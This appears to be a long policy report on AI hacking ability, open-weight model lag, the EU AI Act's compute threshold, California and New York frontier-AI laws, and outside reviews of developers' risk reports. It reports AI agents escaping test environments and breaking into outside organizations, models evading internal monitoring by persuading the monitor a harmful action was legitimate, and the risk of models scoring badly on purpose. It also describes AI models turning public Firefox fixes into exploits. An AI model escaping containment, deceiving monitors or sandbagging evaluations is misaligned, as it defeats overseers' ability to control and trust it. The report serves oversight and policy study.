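| 99.5% | 27.8 | 86% |

A model that succeeds at 98% of steps looks only slightly better on single tasks than one that succeeds at 90%, but it completes the attack about 13 times as often. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the ECI formula predicts that a gain of 8 ECI points would raise a model's success rate from 90% to about 98%.

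Irregular's results follow the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on single tasks in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 27% to 59% on scenarios that combine many steps.

The calculation is too simple in two ways. First, agents can often retry a failed step. With one independent retry per step, the 90% model would complete 74% of attacks and the 98% model 99%, so retries narrow the difference. Second, steps vary in difficulty. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. A model that cannot do one of the steps will always fail the attack, however reliable it is on the others, and a new model that can do that step may suddenly succeed most of the time. In both cases, past failures are a poor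 guide to how the next release will perform.

### When open-weight models catch up

A closed model's developer can monitor customers, block suspicious requests and ban accounts. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, and its users can usually remove any refusals its developer trained into it. The time open-weight models take to match closed models' hacking ability is therefore a rough measure of how long these controls can keep that ability from attackers.

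AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well on these tasks as the best models of four months earlier. It got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

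The apparent narrowing is based on two open-weight models, and one of them did worse on the network than the headline range implies. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release, so it lagged by at least seven months there. AISI also warns against using the figures to predict how long open models will need to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

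In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first model headed for open release to succeed on The Last Ones, about three months after Mythos Preview. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it, according to TechInformed. But on 41 harder tasks, leading US models achieved full control of the target in 20, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none, The Decoder reports. The time between first successes can therefore be short even when a large difference in ability remains.

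Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At one success in ten, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures. Open models also make attempts cheap. A full-length run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, repeating runs would not help with a step the model can't do.

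Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with four months for open models in general. By contrast, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which was only four months older, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Irregular's test results fall somewhere in between. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leaders.

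### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. She introduced the term in a 2025 essay arguing against trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities permanently in a few hands. The first model with a new capability is very expensive to build, but later ones cost less and less, so more and more people can build or obtain them. Preventing that would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to harm. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

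Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was close to a trial of this idea. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders before attackers had anything comparable. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak.

The main doubt is whether a few months is long enough to fix the flaws that models find. A model finds a flaw in hours or days, but somebody then has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. A hospital or factory may depend on equipment whose manufacturer rarely issues updates or no longer does. For such equipment, even ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, would have been a short time.

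In September, the software developer jyn (2026) argued in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time. Z.ai had just released GLM 5.3-flash, a smaller model that runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and another group had already published a version with its refusals removed. But jyn also thinks defenders have a chance they never had before, because frontier models can find and fix flaws faster than people can.

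GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models still lag by AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, one able to beat Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, since open models have lagged further behind on whole networks than on short tasks. A company that reviews its security once a year could easily have no review scheduled before then.

The buffer also gives the public less time if a developer detects a capability but keeps it secret, and more if the developer warns people. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The announcement gave defenders some weeks' notice before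 Astra's release.

### Fixes that attackers can read first

Fixing a security flaw can briefly make users less safe. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update reaches users' computers, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Turning that information into a working attack used to take a lot of skill and time, which limited the danger.

GLM-5.3 can now do that work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests run for Epoch AI in which the model attacked six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each one came out. Visiting a malicious page let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

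The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker without a working set-up might therefore have to spend far more than $1,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google Chrome as on Firefox, without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better instructions or stronger open models.

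Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. If a fix becomes public the day after an update, users wait six days to receive it, and an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an exploit has four days to use it. If a company tests each update for two weeks before installing it, the attacker has 18 days.

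That delay used to be a reasonable precaution, because a faulty update could stop work across a company and attackers were usually slow to exploit a new fix. That risk remains, but waiting has become more dangerous. The company could install browser fixes immediately on most machines and keep the longer test for the few systems where a failure would be serious. Keeping code secret offers only limited protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from fixes to Windows, whose code is not public.

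### Defenders with older models

The harm from using an older model for defence depends on what attackers can find. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that the newest models can detect, and an older model has a 90% chance of finding each one. The older model then has a 12% chance of finding them all, while a model with a 98% chance of finding each flaw has a 67% chance. Many organizations that must wait for approval to use a new model will check their code with the older one while attackers use any model they choose.

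Being allowed to buy the newest model doesn't always solve the problem, because safeguards that hinder attackers can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had often refused many defenders' requests. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses less. Small companies without a security team may need the help most, but they are less likely to apply for access.

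Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to help fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models in the summer of 2026, The Decoder reports. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their own systems. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, since they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single repair protects every user who installs it.

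The number of steps in an attack can also help defenders, who don't have to find every flaw to stop it. If better protection lowers an attacker's success rate per step from 98% to 90%, the chance of completing 30 steps falls from 55% to 4%. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which released a fix on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder, even when the next published fix reveals a new flaw.

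Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall. The answer probably differs between organizations. A browser maker with weekly updates and early access to frontier models can use the buffer well. A small firm with an old server and nobody to update it gains nothing when someone else finds and fixes a flaw, and the published fix may even help an attacker get in.

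## The EU's AI Act: fixed dates and a compute threshold

Lawmakers usually need years to change a law. The European Union first proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and began enforcing it against the developers of the most capable models more than five years later, in August 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

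### From the first draft to enforcement

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, based its 2021 draft on what people use AI for. The draft distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A program that only ranks job applicants fits easily into this scheme, but a general-purpose model doesn't, because it can also write poems and look for security flaws.

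OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the draft was 19 months old. During negotiations, the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) added a chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until a year later.

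All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The best ECI scores on the law's main dates, from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, were:

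| Date | Stage of the law | Leading model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political agreement | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| August 2026 | Enforcement powers | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score rose by 36 points between the agreement and the start of enforcement, almost twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Only 4 of those points came before the Act entered into force. OpenAI released the first reasoning models six weeks after that, so lawmakers finished the text just before progress sped up.

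We can't tell from the scores whether the law still suits the technology, because the ECI measures ability, not harm, and many of the Act's rules don't depend on ability. A ban on unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights makes as much sense for a model that scores 162 as for one that scores 126, and so does a duty to publish a summary of the training material. Rules that rely on a technical measure are more likely to go out of date, and the scores are a reason to check those first.

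The Act's transition period also outlasts some models. Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 more than a year before that deadline. GPT-5 does not get the extra time because it came out five days too late.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

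In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that they would give organizations more time to prepare for the rules on "high-risk" AI, which cover uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start of those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

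The regulation attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities, rather than to the speed of AI. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

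The amendments also added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation cites the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption as the reason. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Even this comparatively quick change took almost eight months from proposal to adoption, during which the best ECI score rose from 153 to 162.

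The AI Act may give companies a reason to keep old versions. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV-screening tool in 2027, for example, can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, the upgrade would end the exemption, and the company would have to pay for compliance as well as retesting.

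### The first requests to developers

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before then it could only ask for cooperation. The EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

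Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes supervision until then as very cooperative. Developers of the most advanced models also got questions about their additional duties.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of such requests. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible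 for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. Some argue that its research exemption excludes testing, which would be a serious gap because both incidents happened during tests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a firmer position in September, saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026).

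So far, regulators are known to have asked questions, but not to have imposed fines or recalls. They will also struggle to investigate as quickly as companies release models. OpenAI has released two Astra models since the summer, so a finding about the models involved in the incidents would concern versions it has already superseded. A finding about the company's security procedures could still be useful, because those can stay the same from one model to the next.

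### Why lawmakers chose a number known before release

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a model is classified this way if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

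Developers can estimate the total in advance. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, this gives about 10^25 FLOP. The full count also includes compute used to improve the model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

Testing the finished model would measure its abilities more directly, but the results would come late. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introductory text, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release. But developers have to reserve computing power before training starts. The next recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this as the reason the threshold is practical. A developer can know during training that the extra duties are coming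 and prepare for them.

Compute has other advantages for a regulator. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that authorities can measure and detect it, and that only a few companies make the necessary chips. The threshold also spared most small developers, because training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

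### How the threshold ages

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, but the uncertainty is wide. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. Enforcement began 2.65 years after the political agreement, so a yearly fall of r adds up to r^2.65:

| Yearly fall | Total fall over 2.65 years | Compute now needed for what took 10^25 FLOP |
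|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 115-fold | 9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | about 50,000-fold | 2 × 10^20 |

At the sixfold rate, a training run that cost €50 million in December 2023 would cost about €430,000 in August 2026, even if the price of computing had not fallen. A developer could reach the same capability while staying far below the threshold.

These figures are extrapolations. Epoch's estimate is based on benchmark scores of frontier models, and a small developer may not know the methods that made the leaders more efficient. A model with the same average score could also be weaker at the tasks that matter for safety. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the threshold is now 18 times too high to cover a model as capable as one that would have just reached it in 2023.

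Leading developers keep training with more compute, which creates the opposite problem. The threshold was meant for a handful of exceptional models, but it could soon cover many ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Commission wants to single out the most advanced models, and Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the best models. That points to raising the threshold as the frontier advances. *The Closing Window* focuses on models that could cause a catastrophe, and argues that the threshold must fall if developers can train such models with less compute. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, because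 a model that can help with a cyberattack is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

The Act's threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses to produce long chains of reasoning for users, although it counts the training that teaches the model to reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches duties to this later computation. It cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or letting a model compute for longer in use. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

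*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two kinds of compute:

estimated capability = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute in use)

If the weights a and b were equal, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference by using ten times as much when it runs. The measure would be more complete, but regulators could no longer calculate it reliably before release, because the same model might use a few hundred tokens on one customer's question and a million on another's. The law would therefore lose the advance notice that made training compute attractive.

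### How the Commission can correct the number

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting one, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can consider the model's number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools.

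The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. At Epoch's central rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 over those three to six months. The delay is manageable if the Commission reviews the threshold regularly, but the official text still had the original 10^25 in July 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

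A reasonable argument against changing the threshold often is that developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a change during a run could impose duties they hadn't prepared for. In a study for the Commission, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular review periods and a notification when a developer commits the resources for training. A fixed review date would let developers plan for a change even if they didn't know its size.

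Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in the same collection, propose using benchmarks instead. Their method combines a model's scores on several tests and compares the result with the combined score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Experts would update the approach every six months, about as long as the frontier takes to gain 7 ECI points. The method would catch a capable model that needed little training compute. But the regulator would have to wait until it had a model to test, and developers might make the model score badly on purpose, a risk the researchers try to reduce.

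An easy first filter based on compute, followed by tests of models near or below the threshold, would avoid the worst faults of both methods. It would need a lot of staff, because the power to designate individual models is of little use if nobody has time to find them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit.

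### The dispute over timing

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to write good rules. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The AI Act's history supports waiting to legislate, because a later law could have drawn on more experience. The first draft had no chapter on the models that would dominate the debate two years later. Lawmakers chose training compute as their measure shortly before reasoning models made the compute used to run a model much more important. They also set a starting date for the high-risk AI rules before the technical standards were ready. Companies that prepared for August 2026 may have spent money on requirements that the EU later postponed,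 and it concedes in the amending regulation that the compliance burden was heavier than expected.

The case for acting early is that institutions take a long time to build. If the Commission had waited until April 2026 to propose a law, when Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack, and that law had taken as long as the AI Act, enforcement would have started in mid-2031. Instead, the AI Office could demand answers within weeks of the summer's incidents. Waiting also gives companies time to build more products on models that regulators might later want to restrict. Recalling a model would be much more disruptive once hospitals, banks and public services relied on it.

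The argument for waiting applies most strongly to detailed technical requirements, which regulators can get wrong in ways they learn about only through experience. It applies less to powers to inspect models and demand information, because regulators need those powers to gain that experience. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. The Act partly follows this advice by letting the Commission change the compute threshold, but moving the high-risk dates required a new regulation.

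### The Code of Practice

The EU puts some of the detail of the duties for general-purpose models in a Code of Practice rather than in the statute. Independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, less than a month before those duties took effect. This took about ten months, compared with more than three years from the Commission's first draft of the Act to its adoption. But the best ECI score still rose by about 11 points during those ten months.

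Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Developers that don't sign can meet their legal duties in another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

Some of its commitments should go out of date slowly because they concern the company rather than the model. One requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements can stay the same when a developer releases a stronger model,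 although the people responsible may need better tests and more time.

The code can change faster than the Act, but it has less legal force. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognized) is legally presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give them that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Given how long the standards for high-risk systems have taken, the code will probably remain the main technical guide for several more generations of models.

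## California's and New York's laws, and outside reviews of new models

California and New York tie most of their rules for frontier AI to events such as a model release or a serious incident, so developers' duties recur with each release. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

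### What a release triggers in California

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion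 in damage. No state agency has to approve the report or the model.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. For models they use internally, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

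A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are short compared with the time between releases, but the definition of an incident is narrow. If a model's break-in injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI and Anthropic to report the summer's break-ins by their models.

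The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any change. The best ECI score has risen by about 24 points since Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so the department will have a lot of progress to consider in its first review.

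Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely because the law requires each company to follow rules it wrote itself.

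### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. They also define large developers by revenue instead of training compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

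| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

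MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers will pay fees to fund the supervision, and that the final law dropped the third-party audits that were in earlier drafts. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so it could respond to a new kind of model without waiting for the legislature, which California's supervisor mostly can't do.

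### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state rules, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court or attach conditions to funding. A general override would need an act of Congress.

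Proposals for such an act were still circulating in October 2026. One was a leaked draft by Anthropic, which had supported SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz doubts that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

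A single national law would spare developers from following several slightly different state laws. But if Congress cancels the state requirements before a federal agency is ready to enforce federal ones, models released in the meantime could avoid both. The states have a more limited way to reduce duplication. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's incident reports, and California's law has a similar provision.

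### What METR concluded about the July models

Neither state requires outsiders to check a developer's claims about risk. Anthropic has invited such checks, and their timing shows how hard it is to keep up with new models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

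Writing for METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

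One weak point was a benchmark of "covert capabilities", which Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access"), reports that METR thought the benchmark missed some ways to evade monitoring, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later did this in real incidents. METR recommended testing the whole monitoring system by attacking it.

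The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so METR could not check the claims against Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The internal report contained examples of worrying behaviour that were not in the public version. After seeing them, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker and some risks of sabotage were higher than the public evidence suggested.

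### Whether the judgement carried over

Anthropic published the Risk Report on 14 August. METR's review followed 67 days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out 20 days after that. The review was already out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in early September.

METR concluded that risk was low because models were not very capable. That reasoning weakens with each stronger model, so the conclusion does not carry over to Fable 5.2, which scores about 11 ECI points higher than Fable 5, the best public model in July. The risk may still be low, but showing that takes new evidence. METR's criticisms of the monitoring should stay valid for longer, since replacing the model does not by itself fix the monitor.

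METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also came late, on 5 November, four days before Fable 5.2's release. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. A warning is most useful before developers build the next model, and this one came almost four months after the date it concerned.

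Reviews of Anthropic's February report were also late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on 8 May, covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, published its review of the chemical and biological risks in July, when Fable 5 was already out. Anthropic had answered more than 70 questions for that review over two months.

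In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 about five weeks after the model's release, before Anthropic had announced a stronger one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that evidence.

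### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who already works inside a company can start while a model is still in training. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, a workspace and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, details of its models' architecture.

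Anthropic cannot veto what this METR team publishes. It can require the team to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories, but METR can say publicly how much access it had. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish anything.

On 5 November, METR published a study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. METR saw a great deal of evidence, but some of it was redacted from the published study. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see where evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of it could be read in several ways.

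OpenAI's version is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI instead announced limited pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and may explain publicly how OpenAI limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. If models keep setting new records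 every 53 days, they will set about two during Apollo's project, so the assessors' findings about OpenAI's methods should stay relevant longer than their findings about any one model.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

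A harsher criticism is that reviewers who work at a company's invitation cannot act as regulators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish its findings, which may embarrass a company but can't stop a release.

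### Disclosure or approval before release

Laws like SB 53 keep up with new models automatically, because each release brings a new report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts support for SB 53 among the company's costly contributions to safety and says Anthropic argued for a stronger version. The main weakness is that developers choose much of what the public learns. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. What is left out can matter, as METR changed its view of the monitoring in its October review after seeing unpublished examples.

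In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it. This would make disclosure laws more useful, but companies would have to reveal methods they now keep secret.

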